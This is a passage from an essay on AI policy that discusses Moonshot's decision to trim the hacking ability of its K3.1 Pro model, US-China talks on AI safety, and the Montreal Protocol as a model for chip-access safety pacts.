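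A follower might hold back for its own reasons. A week before the launch, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment, but a company about to publish its model worldwide would have noticed it. American politicians had also been discussing a ban on Chinese models. If reasons like these were decisive, Moonshot's restraint is stronger evidence of government influence than of the chances of a voluntary pact.

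Trimming K3.1 Pro helped only if the untrimmed version would have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3, which attackers can use instead. In that case, Moonshot kept the best free hacking tool from becoming more powerful. In a weakest-link problem, the developer of the strongest open model matters almost as much as the one with the weakest safeguards.

### Pressure on outsiders, and talks with them

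Governments have more ways to influence followers than a group of companies does. For example, they can ban the followers' models at home. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* that Zuckerberg called banning Chinese models "not an effective solution". Moonshot would lose some American customers under a ban, but the ban would not remove the copies people already have or stop anyone abroad from using the models.

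The two governments have also talked, and the main result of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to continue a dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents, but made no binding commitment. The day after the summit, Trump ruled out closer cooperation, saying "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

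A lead is a good reason not to slow down alone, and perhaps not to share technology. It is a weaker reason to refuse a joint slowdown, because two countries that slow down equally stay the same distance apart, which the country behind has more reason to object to. Xi's calls for coordination are therefore worth testing, though China has given up nothing for them so far and they might be a way to get the leading country to wait. Someone would have to propose terms to find out whether China is serious. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem, much the same distrust Cowen finds among the American chief executives.

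The Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders better. Its members agreed to stop buying ozone-destroying chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop selling to them, so staying out meant losing trade. Rich members also set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China joined the next year. Like these trade limits, chip controls deny outsiders something valuable and slow down those that might otherwise take the members' place. But a country could escape the Montreal limits by joining, whereas Moonshot has no safety pact to join and no promise of chips if it behaves carefully. The current controls can hold a follower back but give it no reason to be safer, and they encourage China to build chips that outsiders cannot withhold. A pact could instead let developers rent chips if they accept inspections and keep dangerous weights private. This would be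 similar to the first of the three unequal developers paying the third, but Washington would have to be willing to sell to a rival it is trying to keep behind.
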